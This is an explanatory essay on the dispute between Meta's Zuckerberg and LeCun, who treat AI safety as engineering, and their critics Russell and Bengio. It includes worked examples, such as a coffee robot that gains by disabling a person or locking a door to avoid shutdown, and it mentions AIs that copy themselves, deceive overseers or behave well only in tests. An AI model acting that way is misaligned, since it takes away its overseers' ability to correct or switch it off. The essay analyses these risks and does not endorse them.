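# AI safety as ordinary engineering: the argument of Meta's leaders against catastrophic risk

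## Who makes the claim, and what the dispute is about

The engineering view of AI safety is that people will make artificial intelligence safe the way they made aircraft and cars safe, by building a machine, watching where it fails and correcting it over successive versions. Its best-known defenders are Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta (called Facebook until 2021), and Yann LeCun, who led AI research there until late 2025. Their opponents hold that very capable AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction, and that people cannot rely on correcting failures after they happen to remove that risk.

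Zuckerberg stated an early, short version of this view in February 2016, in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer. Zuckerberg said that talk of AI's dangers reminded him of someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day exist and might crash. In his account, "people developed planes first and then took care of flight safety", and nobody would ever have built a plane if they had put safety first. He expected AI to develop in the same way.

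The interview took place in Berlin. The German journalism scholar Volker Lilienthal dates its publication in the Sunday newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* to 28 February 2016. Zuckerberg had come to the city to collect the first Axel Springer Award, and he also held a public question session there with LeCun. According to The Quint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s new focus in life is artificial intelligence*, much of that session was about supervised learning, in which a program learns to recognise patterns from examples that people have labelled. Facebook then used AI for tasks such as making suggestions to News Feed users, so the remark about planes was a forecast about machines that did not yet exist.

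Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Zuckerberg also told Döpfner that the machines people build serve people by default, and that this should stay so "unless we really mess something up". He thought Elon Musk's public warnings about AI were somewhat hysterical. He gave the example of chess computers, which he said beat people because people designed them to be that good, not because they simply learned it.

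That example is now outdated, but this doesn't refute the claim. In 2017 the laboratory DeepMind showed a program, AlphaZero, that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its designers supplied none of its skill, but they did choose its goal, which was to win. The engineering view depends only on the weaker premise that people choose the goal, even when they don't write the method.

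In the remark about planes, building comes first and safety follows from what the builders learn. The remark about defaults is about control, and depends on the assumption that a machine has only the purposes its makers gave it. A person could accept the first remark as accurate history and still doubt the second.

### The speakers and their posts

Zuckerberg has run the company throughout, so he could speak for it in 2016 and still can, but his tone has changed. In July 2025 he wrote a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that helps each user pursue their own aims. He granted in it that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

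In September 2026, Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports both the delay and his refusal to back a coordinated slowdown, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just proposed. Zuckerberg argues that each laboratory already has enough reason to slow down when safety requires it, because users will not want an AI that disregards their instructions and companies are liable for harm their systems cause. He also backed independent evaluators. The delay differs from building first and addressing safety afterwards, since Meta held the model back before releasing it to the public. But it fits the wider engineering view, in which builders find and fix faults without waiting for a treaty or a moratorium.

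Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, put the point more bluntly that month. He said that AI safety was fundamentally an engineering matter, not a legal one, and that people can control AI systems because people build them. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg agreed with Huang "on this point". But that sentence comes right after Huang's remark that market pressure would hold companies to account, so it is unclear whether Zuckerberg was endorsing that remark or the claim about engineering.

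LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to launch its research laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and later became chief AI scientist. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he spent twelve years at the company, seven of them as chief AI scientist, so he took that post in about 2018. He is also a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind almost all current AI. Hinton and Bengio have since become two of the most prominent people to warn about the technology, so the dispute divides the small group that founded the field.

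LeCun himself raised the question of his employer's influence on his opinions in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*. He said that working at Meta undoubtedly coloured his opinion "to some extent", but that it also let him see people's motives from the inside, and that these were not the motives outsiders supposed.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris company whose chief executive is Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at FAIR. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) traces the firm to a project inside FAIR that Zuckerberg supported until Meta shifted its priorities to catching up with competitors. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, on the premise that the rest of the industry is building the wrong kind of system. The views LeCun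 has expressed since leaving are his own, not Meta's, and he has a commercial interest in his claims about which designs have a future.

Meta's current head of AI sounds quite unlike him. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, founded the data-labelling company Scale AI and joined Meta in 2025 to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs. In November 2026 he wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that the choices of the next year would strongly affect the future. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, or of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own capabilities.

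Wang did not present this as a quarrel with his employer, and in a separate post he praised Zuckerberg's work on safety, including the Muse delay. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) also records his complaint about "lazy thinking" in the industry, meaning the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. Even so, his doubt about control, which LeCun rejects outright, means there was no single Meta position by late 2026.

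### The argument from 2016 to 2026

After the interview with Döpfner the argument kept its shape while the machines in the comparison changed.

- 2016: In the year of the aeroplane remark, the comparison with cars joined the one with planes.
- 2019: LeCun debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bengio and others in public on Facebook, over whether a machine with a harmless goal would resist people who tried to switch it off.
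- 2023: Speaking to TIME, LeCun compared AI with the turbojet, which took decades of careful engineering to become safe.
- 2025: He likened people's future relation to intelligent machines to that of a boss whose staff are cleverer than the boss.
- June 2026: The argument returned as a reply to a proposed treaty on AI.
- October 2026: LeCun professed "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with AI systems, which he called preventable, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports.

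LeCun repeated the aviation comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026, and made it stronger. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI advances gradually and in many fields at once (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Three years earlier he had claimed less, calling AI safety a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system.

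### The terms of the dispute

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a machine to maximize or minimize. A car's route planner, for example, may minimize travel time. A *guardrail* is a condition that a system's actions must satisfy while it pursues a task. If the driver sets the planner to avoid tolls, it must choose the fastest toll-free route, even when a toll road would be faster. LeCun wants designers to hard-wire guardrails into future AI.

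*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. If someone asks an assistant program to clear a full inbox, an aligned assistant files the old messages and flags those that need an answer. A misaligned one might empty the inbox by deleting everything, including the messages that need an answer. Zuckerberg uses the word mostly with users in mind, and expects alignment to become a selling point. Makers and users can want different things, so it matters whose intention the system follows.

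A *language model* is a system that developers train first to predict text one piece at a time, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The word suggestions above a phone's keyboard are a small example, and ChatGPT is a very large one. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that the method suits text well because the number of possible words is finite, so the model can assign a probability to each even though no system can know exactly which comes next. In one common form of the further training, people rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model so that good answers score higher and bad ones lower.

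An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, rather than only answering questions. A chatbot asked about trains to Lyon lists the departures, while an agent opens the booking site, picks a seat, pays for it and puts the journey in the calendar. The user may notice a chatbot's mistake before buying a ticket, but an agent that makes a mistake has already spent the money.

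LeCun places his hopes in the *world model*, a learned component that predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. People use something like it when they see a glass near the edge of a table and know, without trying, what a nudge would do. If s(t) stands for the state of the world at time t and a(t) for an action at that time, a world model is a function f with

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

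Such a function can also be used for planning: the user specifies a goal state, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that, according to f, leads to it. According to LeCun, a pure language model does no such search, though developers can add one by having the model generate many answers and a second network pick the best.

A *superintelligence* is a machine that outperforms people in practically every intellectual task. A cheap chess computer already beats nearly all its owners, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform its owner in law, chemistry and business the way the chess computer does at chess.

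LeCun accepts that machines will reach and surpass human-level intelligence. He told James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, that there was "no question" they would one day match people in all domains, including science. But he disputes that greater intelligence would make them want power, and he expects them to reach that level gradually. The disagreement is therefore about systems that both sides think are possible, and about how much the experience of building less capable ones will help with them.

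There is an objection to each of Zuckerberg's 2016 remarks. The objection to his claim that machines serve people by default is the *specification problem*, the difficulty of stating an objective that captures everything people care about. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective with great skill may damage whatever its designers left out.

The *one-try problem* is an objection to the claim that safety follows building. It is the worry that nobody could undo, or learn from, the first serious failure of a very capable system. LeCun attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and paraphrases it to TIME as the belief that if the makers of a superintelligent system get it slightly wrong, it will escape their control as soon as they turn it on.

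## The case that AI will be made safe as other machines were

Proponents of the engineering view answer both objections by saying that people will find and fix the faults in weak machines before they build strong ones. LeCun has made this case in pieces over several years. Much of it dates from 2019, when *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, led to a long argument on Facebook with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the exchange. The case he makes there and in later interviews has five premises.

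1. Nobody has a design for a superintelligence yet, so nobody can engineer its safety yet.
2. Ability will arrive by degrees. Builders will have machines at the level of a rat or a cat before they have one at the level of a person, and they can test these early versions while they are weak.
3. Designers choose a machine's objectives, and they can alter a machine more directly than anyone can alter a person.
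4. Designers will make mistakes, and they will repair them.
5. Nobody will create a threat to humanity's existence by accident. Someone would have to design it as one.

The conclusion is that people will make AI safe in the course of making it work, and need not stop building in the meantime.

If ability grows by degrees, a fault in a future machine will appear first in a weak version, where it does little harm. The designers can change the machine's objective, so they correct the fault before building a stronger version, and they repeat this at each level. If they miss a fault, the damage will still be limited, on this argument, because a mere accident cannot end humanity.

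The lack of a design explains why nobody can demonstrate safety today and why LeCun finds the alarm premature, but it doesn't make any machine safer. The argument rests mainly on gradual arrival and repair. Both also depend on an assumption missing from the list, that what builders learn from a cat-level machine still holds for a much cleverer one. Some faults may appear only once a machine is clever enough. For example, a machine has to be able to tell a test from real use before it can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

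### No design yet

LeCun told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that demanding safe AI now was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930", nine years before the first jet aircraft flew. The comparison is partly sound, because much of safety engineering deals with particular parts, and an engineer cannot write inspection rules for a turbine blade before the turbine exists.

In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI spoke of the need to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun answered that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he likes the example because cats have a mental model of the physical world, a persistent memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan.

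Russell had already replied to this kind of argument in 2019. He argued that the problem affects any system that pursues a fixed, known objective and keeps getting better at it, so people can see the problem without knowing how a future system will work. LeCun responded that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system on an objective in advance, and it then did its task without referring to that objective again, so it could not spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. That was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but it fits today's agents less well because they choose their own steps.

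LeCun still holds the premise and bases it on the limits of language models. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that these models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The next month in Seoul, he argued that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, according to Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

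The argument depends heavily on LeCun's forecast that making language models larger won't produce human-level intelligence. He told The Hub that these models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be so if they reached that level. If his forecast is wrong, a design for human-level AI that he considers unsafe has existed for years.

The premise also weakens the others. If nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like, nobody knows that its designers will be able to change its objective, or that its faults will appear in weaker versions first. LeCun came close to granting this in the same interview. He said that he had a potential solution but that his team had not built it, "so we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said that he had a solution and therefore wasn't worried. An untested design is worth researching, but it gives little reason for confidence.

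### Arrival by degrees

LeCun argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually because machines still lack several abilities it requires. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that it is "not going to be an event", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Machines would have to learn from video how the world works, remember large amounts, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. Each ability needs its own techniques, and researchers then have to make them all work together. He expected this to take at least a decade, and probably much more, because researchers had not yet met many of the obstacles.

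In the meantime, machines would have the right parts but little intelligence. He told The Hub that people would run them in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, where they could switch the program off, and then make them smarter a little at a time. In a public talk in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that starting at the level of a rat or a cat would leave "some time to figure out how to make those systems safe". By then he thought it would take at least five years to get onto a good path to human-level intelligence, and he expected it to take longer.

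LeCun mostly argues that progress will be gradual, meaning that no machine will leap from harmless to all-powerful overnight. His conclusion that AI will be made safe also requires each step to be slow enough for people to find and fix its faults before the next, and ability could grow smoothly but still too fast for that.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a fault does damage at a rate r, and people take a time T to notice and repair it. The damage by then is about

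r × T.

Testing weak machines keeps r small, but in the 2019 debate Bengio worried about what happens later, as systems and organisations gain power. A smarter agent can more easily exploit the gap between its objective and what people wanted, and each gap does more harm. On this account r rises with ability, and T may rise too if the agent's exploits are harder to spot. The product rT can then pass the point of recovery without any sudden jump. LeCun can reply that the tools for spotting faults will also improve. That is plausible, but gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee it.

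Builders also have to use the time they have, and finish testing a machine in a sandbox before they let it out. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who debated against LeCun in Toronto in June 2023, doubted that they would. He told The Hub that people had long advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code, and that companies had done both under commercial pressure.

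LeCun argued that people will not want dangerous machines, so only someone with bad intentions would have a reason to build them. He also told The Hub that if people find they cannot make such machines safe, they will not build them. As examples, he gave nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft, both of which people abandoned despite their promise.

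These examples support him only in part. They show that a society can give up a promising technology. But Orion was to fly by setting off nuclear bombs behind the craft, and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end the project, so the decision was not left to engineers and customers. The danger of radiation was also well known before anyone could build the craft. Giving up the technology works for AI if people recognise the danger in time and can then stop everyone who might go ahead.

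### Changing the machine and repairing mistakes

People influence one another indirectly, through upbringing and law, but LeCun argued in 2019 that designers can change machines' objectives directly and, if necessary, "physically modify their firmware", the software built into the hardware. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge could correct a machine by interacting with it, as parents teach a child, instead of reprogramming it. Bengio accepted that people have much more control over machines than over other people.

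Toward the end of the debate, LeCun said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be open to change and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. He said they disagreed about the risk of "inadvertently producing systems with badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives" and enough power to threaten humanity.

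The main dispute is over whether a designer could lose access to a machine's objective. LeCun finds it hard to see how this could happen, but Russell had offered a mechanism. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Staying on is an *instrumental sub-goal*, something a system pursues only because it helps with its main goal. The robot has the same reason to prevent anyone from changing its objective, because it will not fetch coffee if that is no longer its goal. If Russell is right, people could lose the ability to switch off or correct a machine when they need it most.

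LeCun wrote that designers would make mistakes, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. He told Fridman that guardrails would sometimes prove wrong and people would correct them, and that no mathematical proof would show in advance that AI is safe. He also thought that AI needs no special provisions for safety, because builders will make it safe by making it more useful and easier to control.

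This gives builders a commercial reason to fix faults, and it should work well for those that customers often encounter. People will not buy an assistant that deletes their files every week. But a fault that appears once in a hundred million uses costs the seller nothing until it happens, and buyers cannot tell which products have it.

The claim that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such" is the weakest of the five. Russell answered it with climate change, which nobody designed and which many people regard as an existential threat or close to one. People created corporations to make a profit, and some of those corporations kept selling fossil fuels after they had foreseen the warming. LeCun had himself described an existential threat that nobody designed. He wrote in the debate that societies try to align companies and governments with the common good, and that their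 occasional failure is "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

LeCun made a better version of the claim in a February 2016 Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces in full. He wrote that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, and compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. On this view, accidents can happen, but a catastrophe takes several of them together. Engineers rely on the same reasoning when they add backup systems. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a million. The failures would not be independent if all three safeguards rested on the same mistaken assumption, or if the machine were clever enough to look for ways around them.

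LeCun also wrote in the post that a machine would need a "specifically" malevolent design to take over the world. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies such risks, replied that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine. He said the worry was about sub-goals that harm people incidentally.

### Setting one machine against another

In the same post, LeCun suggested that if somebody built a malevolent general AI anyway, people could build a second AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that, assuming both had the same computing resources, the second AI would win because it would put all its power into that one task, while the first had to spend some on taking over the world. LeCun put the whole post between tags reading "not being really serious", and Muehlhauser took the tags to cover this idea and did not address it.

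In a 2019 Facebook debate, LeCun wrote that a specialised machine built to stop a dangerous AI "will win every time", given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He presented it as one of several fallbacks in case the safeguards in an AI's objective failed. Zador proposed similar "protector robots", at least as well armed as the machines they guarded against.

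Russell called the idea of defensive machines "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took the idea to mean that the machines would have weapons, and said that they too could have bad objectives and might leave people worse off. LeCun replied that the machines would be like police, not soldiers, and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems, never over people.

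The police comparison addresses the purpose of these machines but not Bengio's other point, because a limit on jurisdiction is itself a guardrail that somebody has to write correctly. Designers who can do that reliably have less need of the police, and if they can't, the police may go wrong in the same way as the machines they are meant to stop. However, a narrow objective may well be simpler to write than a general one, so LeCun's fallback could still work where the first machine's objective had failed.

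His claim that specialists always win is harder to defend. A chess program beats a general reasoner because the rules of chess confine both players to the board. A rogue AI could copy itself to other computers or deceive the people who run the defences. An AI built to stop it would have to handle all of that, which would make it much less of a specialist.

Bengio also raised the possibility of machines clever enough to foil people's attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful machines to set those objectives. He compared this to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one neural network produces fake photographs, for example, while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Bengio, a co-author of the 2014 paper that introduced the method, objected that such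 judges tend to be biased and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output. A powerful machine supervised by another might likewise learn to exploit its supervisor's errors.

In 2024 LeCun gave a broader version of the fallback on the Lex Fridman Podcast: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". This version relies more on the number of AI systems than on their specialisation. LeCun argues that many groups will build AI, some will make it controllable, and people can use the good systems against the bad. Fridman objected that with nuclear weapons it mattered a great deal who got them first. LeCun replied that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for that, and claimed that others had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months. The fallback therefore also depends on AI arriving gradually, since it works only if no single system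 gets far ahead of the rest. It adds some protection against one bad machine, but much less if progress is faster than LeCun expects.

### Possible, possible in time, and easy

People on both sides often fail to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that safe superintelligence is possible, meaning that a safe design exists and people could find it. A stronger claim is that they can find it by trial and error before a mistake does irreparable damage. The strongest is that doing so will be easy.

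Hardly anyone in the 2019 debate denied that safety is possible, and on this point Russell and LeCun differ mainly in how optimistic they are. Russell thought it hopeless to work out the right values in advance and install them, but he concluded that "we need to change the way we do AI", which makes sense only if another way could succeed. LeCun told an audience in 2025 that designing objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem" but "not an infeasible problem either".

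The aviation comparison is evidence for the middle claim, which is the one in dispute. LeCun said at the same talk that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up. He credited the jetliner's record to decades of work by its designers. The comparison therefore describes a mature machine after a long period of development. It leaves out how much harm that development will cause along the way, which is what his critics are asking about.

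Bengio suggested that the disagreement might be partly about how much risk is acceptable. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. The number was only an illustration, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million deaths on average, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

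LeCun has described AI safety as a whole as difficult, though critics often suppose he claims it is easy. "I'm not saying it's going to be easy," he wrote in a passage that appears in the forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, where he also said that getting AI slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. He called it a "difficult, arduous engineering project" to The Hub, and told Fridman that it was "not a simple problem". In the 2023 interview with TIME, he described a complicated problem that nobody had begun to solve, but also said that designing the guardrails is "not as difficult an issue as people have made it to be", because it resembles designing laws for people.

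He has called some parts of the problem easy, though. In the Facebook debate he wrote that the behaviours Russell feared were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that controlling machines would be "much, much easier" than controlling people. But he also wrote that he and Russell agreed that "designing good objectives is hard".

These remarks are consistent if they concern different tasks. Once designers have thought of a bad behaviour, it may be simple to add a term that penalises it. It is harder to think of every bad behaviour beforehand, and LeCun expects designers to discover many of them only after machines go wrong. Richard Mallah, who worked on AI risk at the Future of Life Institute, answered in the debate that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong reasons to sell the machines before the job is done.

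## The case that the right objective cannot be written down in advance

Mallah's point that there are too many caveats to write down is a short version of an argument Stuart Russell had been making for about five years. Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016, according to Time's *Stuart Russell*. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* divides his argument into two parts. First, the objective people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Second, any sufficiently capable machine will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

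Russell's argument doesn't require a machine with instincts. LeCun and Zador argued in Scientific American that animals evolved a drive to survive and that AI, which did not evolve, has no such drive. They wrote that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Russell can accept all of this, because he worries that the machine will serve exactly the goal people set and that they will have left something out.

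### The variables left out

Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k < n of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

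Competition for resources pushes variables left out of the objective to extremes. If lowering an unlisted variable frees up time, money or space for raising a listed one, the machine has no reason to stop lowering it until no more can be freed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can write only an incomplete objective, called a *proxy*, that mentions J of them, where J is smaller than L. A robot then changes the world in small steps to raise the proxy as far as it will go.

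Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is

U = A + B + C + D,

and the limit on users' attention and on screen space is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize only A + B. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, C and D start at 6, and A and B start at about 3.7. The total value U is then about 19.5. As the system increases A and B at the expense of C and D, U rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when A and B are about 7.1 and C and D are zero.

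The proxy rises throughout, from about 7.5 to 14.1, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress. The early rise in U is also a problem for the plan to test machines while they are weak. A weak optimizer or a short test might stop near U's peak, and the designers would conclude that their objective was sound.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

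Their main theorem is that, for any level of value u, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below u if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When that condition fails, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy without making the person permanently worse off.

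The theorem makes the strong assumptions that more of every attribute is always better, that every attribute uses up the same limited resource, and that the robot pushes the proxy to its limit. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one anonymous referee wrote that the first two assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real learning problem. Many things people value don't compete with a machine's task at all. For example, making users' gardens uglier would not improve a recommender system's performance.

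Another referee rejected the whole setup, arguing that engineers design AI for specific, limited tasks and that part of their job is to test a particular objective until the system performs acceptably. This is close to LeCun's view. But people now give a single agent many kinds of task, and nobody can test the objective of each one beforehand.

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post, disputes the assumption that the robot pushes its proxy to the limit. It argues that a clever machine would know its picture of the world was incomplete, and so would avoid extremes and prefer steps it could reverse. One commenter objected that the post never explained why caution would be the best policy for such a machine. The argument also gives people little reassurance, since a machine could store humanity's DNA and treat eliminating humanity as reversible.

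A simpler proposal is to give machines modest targets. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that makes widgets. It can make 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. If its objective is to make as many as possible, domination is its best option. If its target is 15, it seems to have no reason to make more.

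But the target brings a subtler incentive. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15. If v is the number of widgets it makes, its expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

An AI that averages 15 widgets but typically misses by 2 scores −4. If it took control of its suppliers and typically missed by only 0.1, it would score −0.01. It can therefore gain by controlling more of the world even though its target is only 15 widgets. But the gain is small, and a modest penalty for interfering with suppliers would cancel it.

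Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also reached results that favour LeCun, who wants people to change a machine's objective whenever bad effects emerge. In one version of their model, a person checks on a robot at intervals of length δ and can switch it off or give it a new proxy. If the robot changes the world at a speed below ε, it can move the world by at most ε × δ between checks. The person is better off after each interval as long as the current proxy remains a good guide over that distance. Correction works if this product stays small, as with r × T, the rate of damage multiplied by the time people take to notice and repair it.

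The result also requires the robot to waste nothing and each new proxy to contain the attributes that the person cares about most at the time. A referee objected that choosing those attributes requires knowing the person's true preferences, and that a designer who knew them could simply give the robot those preferences. In practice, this objection is too strong. People who can't list everything they value often still notice when something has gone badly wrong, such as every recommended video being the same, although they may notice late.

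The paper considers another remedy, a robot that holds constant every attribute its objective leaves out. A referee pointed out that if a tree's height were left out, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree to stop it from growing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also make correction conditional on the robot not hindering the person's ability to change its objective. Russell uses the example of a coffee robot to argue that a machine may have a reason to hinder that ability.

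### The coffee robot

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He sets the example in a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions with known outcome probabilities and rewards. A person might switch the robot off, however small the chance, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, even though nobody built hatred or a desire for power into the robot.

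Russell gave no figures, but the reasoning is easier to check with an example in which the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person switches off the robot is 0.01.

| The robot's plan | Chance of switch-off | Penalty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight for the coffee | 0.01 | none | 0.99 |
| Disable the person first | 0 | none | 1 |
| Disable the person, after designers penalize it | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
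| Take an action the designers did not list | 0.001 | none | 0.999 |

Without a penalty, the robot disables the person and gains 0.01. With the penalty, it goes straight for the coffee, as the designers intended. Then it finds an action they did not think of, such as locking the door behind it, which makes the person much less likely to reach the switch. This scores 0.009 higher than going straight for the coffee, so the robot locks the door.

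In general, suppose an action lowers the chance of switch-off from p to q at a cost of c, and completing the task is worth V. The action pays whenever

c < (p − q) × V.

The penalty therefore has to increase with the value of the task. If the coffee were worth 100 instead of 1, the robot would gain 1 by disabling the person, and a penalty of 0.05 would no longer stop it.

Zador's answer concerns c. He argued that attacking people carries a considerable risk because they would retaliate. If retaliation has probability r of preventing the coffee delivery, disabling the person yields 1 − r, which is worse than 0.99 when r exceeds 0.01. Any other real loss above 0.01 also reverses the result. Zador thought that killing people would almost never be the best plan, which is convincing for a conspicuous attack by a weak robot.

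His point is weaker against quiet interference, such as the locked door or a force field, because it provokes less retaliation than an attack. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. He meant this as a reason not to expect violence, but Russell replied that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

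The risk of retaliation also falls as the robot gets better at avoiding it. A weak robot may leave the off switch alone because interfering would fail, and its designers could wrongly conclude that its objective is sound. A more capable robot with the same objective could behave differently.

Zador also offered a comparison from arithmetic. If someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 are a solution, but not a natural one. People can reasonably be expected to avoid such answers, because they tend to look for simple ones. A perfect optimizer would not favor natural solutions unless its objective rewarded them, though a machine that learns by practice might never find the strange ones. The toy example leaves out training, so it cannot settle whether trained language models pick up such habits from badly specified rewards.

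In one of his replies, LeCun wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself and people can turn it off. That is correct for a single cup. But Elliot Olds had opened the exchange with the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a job that never ends. If the coffee robot has to fetch a cup every day for 100 days, and each day there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers, it will deliver about 63 cups on average, compared with 100 if nobody can switch it off.

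He also argued that instrumental sub-goals are much weaker drives than hard-wired objectives, citing orangutans, which live mostly alone and, he said, do not try to dominate. He is right that the drive is weak in the one-cup example, where staying on adds only 0.01 to the robot's expected value and a small penalty outweighs it. But nothing opposes locking the door, so even a weak drive is enough to make the robot do it.

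His main reply was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes kill people, which is true but no reason to expect engineers to leave out the brakes. The comparison works for safeguards that, like brakes, everyone knows are necessary. But there is no obvious end to the ways a robot could avoid being switched off, and a robot cleverer than its designers will find more of them than they did.

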